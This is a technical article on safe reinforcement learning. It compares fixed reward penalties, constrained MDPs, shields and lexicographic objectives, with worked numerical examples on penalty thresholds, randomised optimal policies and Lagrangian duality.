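# Constraints, shields, priorities and penalties in safe reinforcement learning

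## The safety problem in reinforcement learning and four ways to state it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent repeats this loop many times and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with harm during this process, such as collisions, broken hardware or a patient who receives too high a dose.

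*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, uses the example of a drone delivering a parcel in wind and among other aircraft. If the drone is rewarded only for delivery, it has no reason to keep clear of buildings except that a crash would prevent the delivery. During training, the agent learns what actions do by trying them, and some of the actions it tries are harmful. After training, an agent that always takes the action it rates highest may still rate an unsafe one highest. Standard methods therefore guarantee safety neither during training nor after deployment, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

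### States, policies, returns and costs

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise.

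A run under a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and their total is the return. Most work discounts rewards that arrive later, so that the quantity to maximise is

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. A factor below 1 keeps the total finite when a run never ends. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the expectation, the average over all runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The ordinary reinforcement learning problem is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

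Safe reinforcement learning usually represents safety with a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cost might be 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, or it might measure damage. The expected total cost, $J_C(\pi)$, has the same formula as the expected return, with $c$ in place of $r$. A problem can have several costs, each with its own total.

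Safety can be tracked separately from reward because an agent may still cause accidents that carry a negative reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision with a reward of -100. An agent may still choose to collide because it expects to earn more than 100 elsewhere, because the number has the wrong scale, or because the agent's value estimates are poor in unfamiliar situations. The book also describes a network of drones in which aircraft must stay separated at every moment, delay limits apply statistically over a window of time, and the battery reserve concerns the mission as a whole. It argues that one number cannot express all of these requirements cleanly.

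Not everyone accepts that conclusion. According to the reward hypothesis, which goes back to Richard Sutton, maximising the expected total of a single reward is enough. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), separates two readings of it. The first is advice about research strategy, that the field will progress fastest if it concentrates on problems with a single objective. The second is the narrower claim that one reward function suffices for any problem people want an agent to solve. A separate cost signal with its own limit directly contradicts the second reading, so choosing a formulation partly means taking a side in that dispute.

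### Four formulations

With $J_R$ for expected return and $J_C$ for expected cost, each of the four main formulations fits on one line.

| Formulation | Mathematics | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | $\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$ | a weight $\lambda$ on cost |
| Constraint | $\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$ | a cost limit $d$ |
| Shield | $\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi)$ with $a_t \in A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ at every step | a set of allowed actions for each state |
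| Lexicographic objective | $\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi)$ among the policies that minimise $J_C(\pi)$ | an order of priority |

The fixed penalty trades harm against reward at a set rate, with one unit of expected cost offsetting $\lambda$ units of reward. Using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward at each step makes the problem an ordinary MDP, so any standard MDP algorithm will run on it.

With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on expected cost instead of a penalty per unit of cost, and the agent looks for the highest return within that limit. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP (CMDP). Once a policy is under the limit, reducing its cost further does not improve the objective, whereas with a penalty every reduction does.

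A shield is a mechanism outside the policy that blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions when the policy chooses them. Control engineers use a similar mechanism, the safety filter, which usually works on continuous quantities such as position and speed. Mestres and colleagues distinguish filters from constrained optimisation because a filter can guarantee that the combined system is safe but does not by itself find the best policy under a safety constraint. If a designer trains a policy without the filter and adds the filter afterwards, the combined system may be safe but perform badly.

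The lexicographic objective is named after dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Any reduction in expected cost, however small, outweighs any gain in reward, so reward matters only when choosing between policies with the same expected cost. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, suggest that this ordering suits a critical safety requirement that should come before everything else.

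The shielding overview sorts the field into three categories (changing the reward, adding a cost function, blocking actions) and leaves out lexicographic objectives. This reflects history more than logic, since the formulations developed in separate communities. The standard reference for CMDPs is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its typical problem comes from engineering. A single controller has to keep delays and losses low and throughput high, and it minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits. Operations researchers had already been working on discounted problems with a discounted constraint since at least the early 1970s.

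Lexicographic reinforcement learning dates from 1998, when Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, described a hungry ass halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, but it will starve if it stays to guard both. Their solution ranks policies by the food eaten, then breaks ties by the number of plates stolen. Food counts only up to the amount the animal needs to survive, so many policies tie on the first criterion. These ties are necessary because a lower-ranked objective affects the choice only among policies that tie on the higher-ranked ones. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later provided a family of learning algorithms for such rankings and proved that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies.

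Shielding came to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted an existing idea, a device that enforces a specification while a system runs, for a learning agent. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or corrects the choice afterwards. Their definition of safe reinforcement learning requires the agent to satisfy the safety specification during learning as well as execution.

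### What a guarantee can mean

Two methods can both come with a proof of safety and still give very different assurances. One source of difference is whether the proof concerns the average over many runs or each run separately. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint. Four of them show the range:

- the expected total cost is at most $d$;
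- the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state is at most $\delta$ (a chance constraint);
- the total cost is at most $d$ with probability 1;
- the cost at every single step is at most $d$ with probability 1.

The CMDP limit is the first of these. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it does not guarantee a cost of at most $d$ on every run. Suppose one policy has a single unsafe step in 10 runs out of 100, and another has ten unsafe steps in 1 run out of 100. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 0.1 unsafe steps per run, but the probability of an unsafe run is 0.10 under the first policy and 0.01 under the second. A limit of 0.1 on expected cost therefore admits both policies, while a chance constraint that limits the probability of an unsafe run to 0.05 admits only the second.

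Every run that enters an unsafe state has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of an unsafe run cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below $\delta$ therefore also satisfies the chance constraint, but it rules out some policies that would have met the chance constraint.

The appropriate kind of constraint depends on the harm. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors have a torque limit. Exceeding that limit even once can damage the hardware beyond repair, so a constraint on the average is of little use. When data occasionally arrive late, a constraint on the average may be what the designer wants.

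Safety problems also differ in when the agent must be safe. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes safe deployment, where the finished policy is safe but training may involve violations, from safe exploration, where training must be safe too. Safe deployment is much more common. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment under a limit on expected total cost. They record no theoretical safety guarantee for 12 of them, a guarantee only after convergence for five, and a guarantee during training as well for one. By contrast, of the eight methods in the same table that enforce a fixed limit at every step with probability 1, seven have guarantees both during and after training. These proofs rest on different assumptions, so the counts are weak evidence of which methods work best in practice, but they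 show that including a constraint in the problem statement does not by itself show that the agent respects it while learning.

Violations in a simulator hurt nobody, so many applications can avoid harm during training by using one. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) classes penalties and adjustable weights on cost as soft methods, suitable for training in simulation or for violations from which a system can recover. It reserves hard filters for cases where one violation is catastrophic, and recommends combining soft methods in training with a hard filter at execution. When an agent has to learn on a real machine, violations during training can cause harm.

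What the designer knows about the environment beforehand also matters. With no prior knowledge, nobody can certify any policy as safe, because even the first action might have any effect. Vignola and colleagues call the problem generally ill-posed in that case. Their method assumes an approximate model with a known bound on its error. It also assumes that at least one policy stays within the cost limit, with some margin, under every environment compatible with that model.

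Shields need a model too, although it can be rough. Alshiekh and colleagues ask for a coarse, finite abstraction that is conservative about what the real environment might do. They give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so a shield that can only detect the fall is useless. To detect the last safe moment to brake, the shield needs some information about how cars slow down, but the abstraction can omit everything irrelevant to that. If the real environment does something that the model rules out, the proof no longer applies.

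Finally, a guarantee may hold exactly or only up to some error. An agent without a model has to estimate its expected cost from a finite number of runs, so its estimate will have some error. Mestres and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee. If training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability their method exceeds the constraint by at most the bias of the estimates plus a sampling error that vanishes as the number of runs per update grows. A designer who wants the original limit to hold can train against one that is stricter by that amount. The guarantee also becomes less certain as training gets longer. For example, if each update may fail with probability 0.00001, the guarantee for 1,000 updates holds with probability at least 0.99.

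"With high probability" is easy to misread in this literature. In the theorem of Vignola and colleagues, the probability refers to the learning process, including the data the agent happens to collect, and the theorem limits average cost with that probability. A 95 per cent confidence level in such a theorem does not mean that 95 per cent of runs are free of accidents.

### The three-route example

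A small numerical example lets us compare the formulations on equal terms. A robot cannot stay where it is and must take one of three routes. It chooses once per run, so discounting has no effect. It receives the reward for its route even if an accident happens.

| Route | Accident probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 4 |
| B | 0.05 | 6 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 |

The cost is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected cost of a route equal to its accident probability. A policy consists of three probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ that add up to 1, and its two totals are

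$$J_R = 4p_A + 6p_B + 10p_C, \qquad J_C = 0.01p_A + 0.05p_B + 0.10p_C.$$

A run contains at most one accident, so limiting the expected cost is the same as limiting the probability of an accident here, though not in longer tasks. Each safer route yields less reward, so no route is best for both reward and safety. No policy can bring the expected cost below 0.01, even by always taking the safest route. The four formulations do not all lead to the same choice on these figures, and the choice also depends on $\lambda$ for the penalty and on $d$ for the constraint.

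## Fixed reward penalties for unsafe behaviour

A fixed penalty works with any standard training algorithm, so the hard part is choosing its size. If the agent must never fail, a large enough finite penalty often makes the best policy safe, but if some risk is acceptable, there may be no size that produces the policy the designer wants.

### When a large enough penalty is sufficient

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that must avoid failure with certainty. It starts from the safe set, the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. The remaining states are the failure states and those from which failure is inevitable. A robot that has driven off a shelf but not yet hit the floor is in the second kind of state.

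An agent that stays in the safe set never incurs the penalty, so a larger penalty does not change the value of safe behaviour. The value of leaving the set falls without limit as the penalty grows. Above some finite threshold, leaving is worse than any safe alternative, so every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and earns the highest return any safe policy can earn. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm.

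The theorem requires bounded rewards, a deterministic environment, and a maximum time between leaving the safe set and failing. Without that maximum, an agent could delay failure for so long that discounting would shrink the penalty to almost nothing. The theorem also applies only to exactly optimal policies. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate the values of safe and unsafe states, so an error about one can affect the other, and the paper leaves open whether a finite penalty is still enough when values are estimated this way.

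The threshold can be very large because it grows exponentially with the time to failure. In the shelf example, the robot loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and rewards that shrink by a factor of $e$ per unit of time, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time and about 295 if it lasts 5. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earlier of two linked events, here driving off the shelf rather than hitting the floor.

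The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. In a simulated satellite task, any positive penalty was enough when the agent earned reward only for reaching its target orbit. The threshold rose to 111 when the agent earned reward for being near the right altitude at any speed, because it then also earned reward on paths bound to end in failure.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give an easily derived bound on the penalty $C$. They assume a deterministic environment where failure is permanent and the agent receives $-C$ at every step after it. They also assume that each reward before failure lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that failure happens within $H$ steps once it has become unavoidable.

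Consider an action that makes failure unavoidable. At best, the agent collects the maximum reward for $H$ steps and then pays $C$ forever. The discount weights of the first $H$ steps add up to $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ and those of all later steps to $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, so the action is worth at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\; r_{\max} \;-\; \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\; C.$$

A safe action lets the agent stay safe forever. At worst it then receives the minimum reward at every step, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The unsafe action is certain to be worse if its best case is below the safe action's worst case. Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

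$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound works out as follows.

| $H$ | $0.99^H$ | $C$ must exceed | Equivalent single charge at failure, $C/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | about 23,200 | about 2.3 million |

The agent receives the penalty at every step after failure, so even a penalty of 0.106, which is small next to a maximum reward of 1, adds up. The last row shows why the method suits tasks where danger becomes visible shortly before the accident, such as braking for a pedestrian. Thomas and colleagues used a learned model to look 10 steps ahead and recalculated $C$ during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.

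Many training algorithms also make the policy random. Soft actor-critic, for example, gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, which helps it explore. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions*, a follow-up to the shelf paper, that no finite penalty can rule out unsafe actions entirely under such a bonus, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. A large enough penalty can make the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action is safe in every state from which failure is avoidable, so a designer can train with the bonus and deploy only the most likely actions. The penalty has to grow with the bonus, since a strong enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

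### Learning the penalty from experience

These formulas require facts that a designer may not have, such as the time to failure. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent estimate the penalty while it learns the task. The method allows random environments and defines a policy as safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. It requires that entering an unsafe state ends the run.

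Their theory sets the reward for entering an unsafe state just below

$$(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K},$$

or just below $R_{\min}$ if that is lower. $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends. It matters because a longer run gives the agent more reward to gain or lose. $K$ measures how much control the agent has. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and $K$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. If policies barely differ in risk, a penalty barely changes their relative value, so it has to be larger.

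Computing $D$ and $K$ would require knowledge of every policy, so the practical algorithm sets the penalty without them. It starts with a penalty of zero and tracks the lowest and highest reward received, and the lowest and highest value that the agent has estimated for any state. It then sets the penalty to the lowest value minus the highest value, or to the lowest reward if that is smaller. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the penalty replaces the reward from the environment.

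The substitute leaves out $K$, which equals 1 in a deterministic environment whose safe goals are reachable. In a random environment, the penalty grows through feedback instead, because each accident lowers the agent's value estimates and lower estimates produce a larger penalty next time. In a grid world with lava, the learned penalty was larger when random moves replaced the agent's choices more often.

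The agent still has to enter unsafe states to receive the penalty, so the method does not prevent accidents early in training. It also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that this makes the policies very risk-averse. Their example is that a designer would want to weigh breaking a vase differently from hitting a baby.

### Policies that no penalty selects

In the three-route example, a penalty of $\lambda$ per accident gives the routes these values:

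$$A:\; 4-0.01\lambda, \qquad B:\; 6-0.05\lambda, \qquad C:\; 10-0.10\lambda.$$

Without a penalty the robot takes C. Route A becomes better than C when the penalty $\lambda$ exceeds about 66.7, the point where $0.09\lambda = 6$. Route B beats C only above 80 and beats A only below 50, so it is never the best choice. A designer who can accept an accident probability of 0.05 would want B if the robot has to pick a single route, but raising the penalty moves the accident probability directly from 0.10 to 0.01.

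On a graph of reward against accident probability, the straight line from A to C passes through a reward of 6.67 at an accident probability of 0.05, where B earns only 6. Maximising a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line, so no penalty selects B. If B earned 7, it would lie above the line, and any penalty between 60 and 75 would select it.

At a penalty of exactly 66.7, A and C tie, as does every random mixture of them, so the penalty does not determine where the accident probability falls between 0.01 and 0.10. Massiani and colleagues use a similar tie to show that their theorem does not extend to problems that allow some risk. In their example, the best policy within the risk limit takes a risky action 10 per cent of the time. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At 10, every probability of taking it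 is equally good.

The formula from ROSARL gives a penalty of 150 for the three routes, since the rewards span 6, a run lasts one step and the smallest difference in accident probability is 0.04. This is more than necessary here, because the formula has to cover every possible assignment of rewards between 4 and 10. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the rewards are. The example contradicts this, because a penalty of 100 makes the robot choose A.

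Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that the problem also arises when the options form a continuous range. The task is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. As $x$ grows, $\cos x$ falls and $\sin x$ rises, so the best permitted choice is where $\sin x = \epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.5$, that choice is $x = \pi/6$, which gives $\cos x \approx 0.87$.

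With a penalty coefficient $c$, the quantity to minimise becomes $\cos x + c \sin x$. This function is concave between $x=0$ and $x=\pi/2$, so its minimum is always at one of those two ends, and no coefficient gives $\pi/6$. The function equals 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is well within the limit but the cosine is as large as possible.

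This example applies only partly to reinforcement learning. An agent that can randomise between two policies can reach every point on the line between them, which fills the gap in the trade-off curve. But the two policies still tie at the critical penalty, so the penalty does not determine which mixture the agent should use.

### The argument for constraints and the replies to it

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. Besides missing some solutions, they say, fixed penalties are laborious to tune. The coefficient only sets how heavily violations are weighed against the main objective, so the designer has to train a model to see how far the result meets the requirement. In one test, they wanted a neural network to keep at most half of its parameters. After one run with a coefficient that was too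 strong and one with a coefficient that was too weak, they needed five more to get within one percentage point of the target.

In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. Of 20 fixed penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. When the same 20 numbers were used as step sizes for a multiplier that adjusts during training, 15 of them brought the average to the target. Accuracy was 84 per cent with the multiplier and 74 per cent with the nearest penalty. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might find a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15.

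Another argument for constraints over fixed penalties is accountability. If a designer raises a cost limit from 0.01 to 0.02, anyone reading the specification can see that the requirement is weaker. Lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

The paper discusses five objections and largely accepts the first, that a penalty is the better model for a preference with no natural threshold. Another objection is that penalties fit standard training software, and the paper replies that multipliers use almost the same software and added about 5 and 2 per cent to training time in two tests. It also considers the objection that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results, and replies that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.

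The fourth objection is that constrained problems are hard to solve. Training estimates the constraint from small samples of data, and the multipliers may oscillate or diverge. In the cosine example, the multiplier method converges only with extra damping, which the designer has to set. Ramirez and colleagues answer that the penalised problem is just as noisy and merely moves the difficulty into the choice of coefficient. Their answer is fair, but it weakens the comparison of seven runs with one, which assumes that the constrained run succeeds at the first attempt. The last objection, that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it in use, applies to penalties too.

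None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning, where the data change as the policy changes. They are good evidence that coefficients are awkward to tune, but they do not measure how much harder it is to tune them for a reinforcement learning agent.

The critique also leaves out penalties that apply only to the excess over a limit. With a limit of 0.05 and a penalty of $\rho$ per unit of excess, A and B incur no penalty and C is worth $10 - 0.05\rho$, so B is the best of the three routes for any $\rho$ above 80. *CSPO* (2026) notes that such penalties can be exact at a finite coefficient only if they have a sharp corner at the limit, as this one does, and meet further conditions. Smooth versions, such as the square of the excess, typically need a coefficient that grows without bound. Penalising the excess is also less convenient, because the excess depends on the expected cost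 of the whole policy. The designer can no longer subtract the penalty from the reward step by step, and the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP.

### What no Markovian reward can express

A better reward function cannot always solve the problem if it must be Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a designer has several reward signals, with cost as a negative reward, and a rule that ranks all policies by their expected total for each signal. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markovian reward can reproduce that ranking only if a fixed weighted sum of the signals does.

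The objective "maximise reward within a cost limit" is not a weighted sum of reward and cost, so no Markovian reward ranks policies the same way, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the limit or none does. No Markovian reward reproduces the ranking of a lexicographic objective either, again except in trivial cases.

Two further results concern other kinds of caution. A designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model such caution by transforming the return so that extra gains count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can produce such a transformed return for every possible run. The other result covers instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A suitable reward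 exists for each environment, but no single reward works in all of them. To write one, the designer has to know from which states the agent can get back to the start. Following the advice to penalise the earliest point of no return requires the same knowledge.

These theorems are consistent with the finite-penalty theorem, which concerns only the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate show that for any deterministic policy there is a reward that makes it optimal. Rewarding the robot only for taking route B would work, but the designer would have to know in advance that route B is best. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking of policies more relevant because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal one, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. The reward hypothesis is that one reward is enough for any task. Whether that is true depends on whether the reward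 has to identify the best policy or rank all of them.

### Penalties that are too low or too high

If the penalty is too low, an agent can get more reward by behaving unsafely. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that loses 1 point per step and starts two steps from its goal and one step from a hazard. Entering the hazard ends the run, so the agent stops losing points. The agent therefore does best by entering the hazard unless doing so loses it more than 2 points.

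If the penalty is too high, the agent may stop attempting the task. Suppose the robot in the three-route example could also stay where it is, with no reward and no risk. Once the penalty exceeds 400, route A is worth less than staying, so the robot would never leave. This is the correct solution if the designer requires zero risk, but a designer who would have accepted an accident probability of 0.01 gets a useless robot. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same failure, in which too strong an incentive to avoid risk produces policies that never reach the goal.

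High penalties also make learning noisier. On route A, the standard deviation of the penalised reward is about a tenth of the penalty, so it is about 7 at a penalty of 70 and 100 at a penalty of 1,000. Suppose another route had the same accident probability but a reward of 5 instead of 4. The number of runs needed to detect that difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the agent would need about 200 times as many runs at the higher penalty. It would learn to avoid C but would struggle to learn which safe routes have higher rewards.

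The usable range of penalties can be narrow. *TherapyGym* (2026), a system for training and testing therapy chatbots, compared penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 and chose 0.1. Removing the penalty raised the rate of safety violations from 0.13 to 0.43, while 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training.

A penalty that achieves safety may still reduce performance more than necessary. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated vehicle to follow a path that partly left its permitted lane. With a low penalty, the vehicle stayed within the safety limits in 1.8 per cent of episodes and had a sideways tracking error of 0.53 metres. With a high penalty, it stayed within the limits in every episode, but the error rose to 1.11 metres. A policy trained with a safety filter was also safe in every episode,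 and its error was 0.53 metres.

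## Constrained Markov decision processes and their optimal policies

In the three-route example, no penalty reliably gives the robot an accident probability of 0.05, but a constrained MDP (CMDP) can use that figure directly as its cost limit $d$. In an ordinary MDP, one can work backwards from the end of a run and find the best action in each state separately. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out that this method fails under a cost limit, because the best action in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs in all the others. The standard alternative is to find the whole policy at once with a linear programme.

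### The problem as a linear programme

A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. Expected return is not a weighted sum of a policy's action probabilities. Suppose that an agent stays in a state with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise leaves permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted number of visits is $1/(1-0.9p)$. This is 1 for an agent that always leaves and 10 for one that always stays. For $p = 0.5$, a weighted sum would give the midpoint, 5.5, but the actual value is only about 1.8 because a long stay requires the agent to choose "stay" many times in a row.

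The problem becomes linear if the variables count visits instead. The occupancy measure $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Every such visit brings the same reward $r(s,a)$ and the same cost $c(s,a)$, so expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of the $x(s,a)$. The CMDP becomes

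$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \beta(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$. The second line requires visits to a state to equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. Without it, the solution could contain visits that no policy can produce. The solution gives the policy $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. Some texts multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that it adds up to 1. Return and cost then need the same factor, but Kushwaha and colleagues leave it out.

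An average of occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. In the staying example, averaging the occupancy measures of the agent that always stays and the agent that always leaves gives 5 visits that end in "stay" and 0.5 that end in "leave". The policy with this occupancy measure stays with probability $5/5.5 \approx 0.91$, and its expected number of visits is 5.5. An agent that tosses a coin once, before the run, to choose between always staying and always leaving has the same expected totals.

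### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A run in the three-route example lasts one step, so the occupancy measure consists of the route probabilities:

$$\max\; 4p_A + 6p_B + 10p_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.01p_A + 0.05p_B + 0.10p_C \le 0.05,$$

with the three probabilities adding up to 1. Always taking C breaks the limit, and always taking A leaves most of it unused. If the robot takes C with probability $q$ and A otherwise, it reaches the limit exactly when $0.10q + 0.01(1-q) = 0.05$, which gives $q = 4/9$. The expected reward is then $\tfrac{5}{9} \times 4 + \tfrac{4}{9} \times 10 \approx 6.67$.

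Route B earns only 6 at the same accident probability, so the optimal policy never takes it. A robot limited to a single route would choose B and earn 0.67 less than the optimal policy.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and that one such policy is optimal for every starting distribution. Neither property is guaranteed in a CMDP, though little randomisation is needed. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proves that with $M$ limits, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. This policy depends only on the current state. If reward and cost have different discount factors, such a policy may no longer be optimal, as Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) note in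 *PROSH*.

Randomisation can be unwelcome in practice. After an accident, an operator might struggle to justify a robot's random choice of its most dangerous route. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an algorithm that finds nearly optimal deterministic policies, with a running time polynomial in the problem size and the required precision.

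### Why the best policy may depend on the starting state

Suppose the robot starts half of its runs at a second depot, where the only route has no risk and earns 5. The limit of 0.05 applies to the accident probability averaged over both depots, so the robot can now always take C from the first depot, because $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$. The best action at the first depot has changed, even though its routes and their risks are the same. If the operator later closes the second depot and keeps the policy, the accident probability rises to 0.10, twice the limit.

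Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, found the same effect in a simulated pendulum mounted at the surface of water. The agent had to balance the pendulum upright, with limits on its time under water and the energy applied. When runs usually started near the top, balancing took little energy. The optimal policy could then apply excessive force in other positions, since it rarely reached them. That policy broke the energy limit under most other starting distributions.

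They tested three policies on 100 random starting distributions and counted how often each met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best possible return. The policy optimised for starts near the top succeeded in 33 per cent of cases, the one for uniformly random starts in 51 per cent, and the one for starts at the bottom in 1 per cent. This last policy met the limits more often than the others but was often too cautious with energy.

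Solving the problem again for each distribution took about 16 minutes. Computing a bound from the original solution took 0.03 seconds, and the bound certified 26 per cent of cases for the first policy, while the true figure was 33 per cent. An operator can use such a bound to decide whether a policy needs replacing. A policy could also depend on the starting state and meet a separate limit for each one, but this would require solving one problem per starting state.

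### Duality and Slater's condition

A second way to solve a CMDP puts a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, on exceeding the limit. Each policy receives the score

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a given $\lambda$, this score is the fixed-penalty objective plus a constant. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest score any policy attains. A policy within the limit scores at least its own return, so $g(\lambda)$ is never below the best permitted return. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes $g(\lambda)$. Any difference between this minimum and the best permitted return is the duality gap.

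For the three routes with a limit of 0.05,

$$g(\lambda) = \max\{\,4 + 0.04\lambda,\;\; 6,\;\; 10 - 0.05\lambda\,\}.$$

The first term rises with $\lambda$ and the third falls. They cross at $\lambda \approx 66.7$, where both equal 6.67. The optimal mixture has the same return, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not randomise, its best permitted return would be 6 and the gap would be 0.67.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, even with continuous states and actions. Return is not a concave function of the policy, so the proof averages occupancy measures instead of policies. If one policy is best under a strict limit and another under a loose one, averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that meets the average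 of the two limits and earns the average of the two returns. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which makes the duality gap zero.

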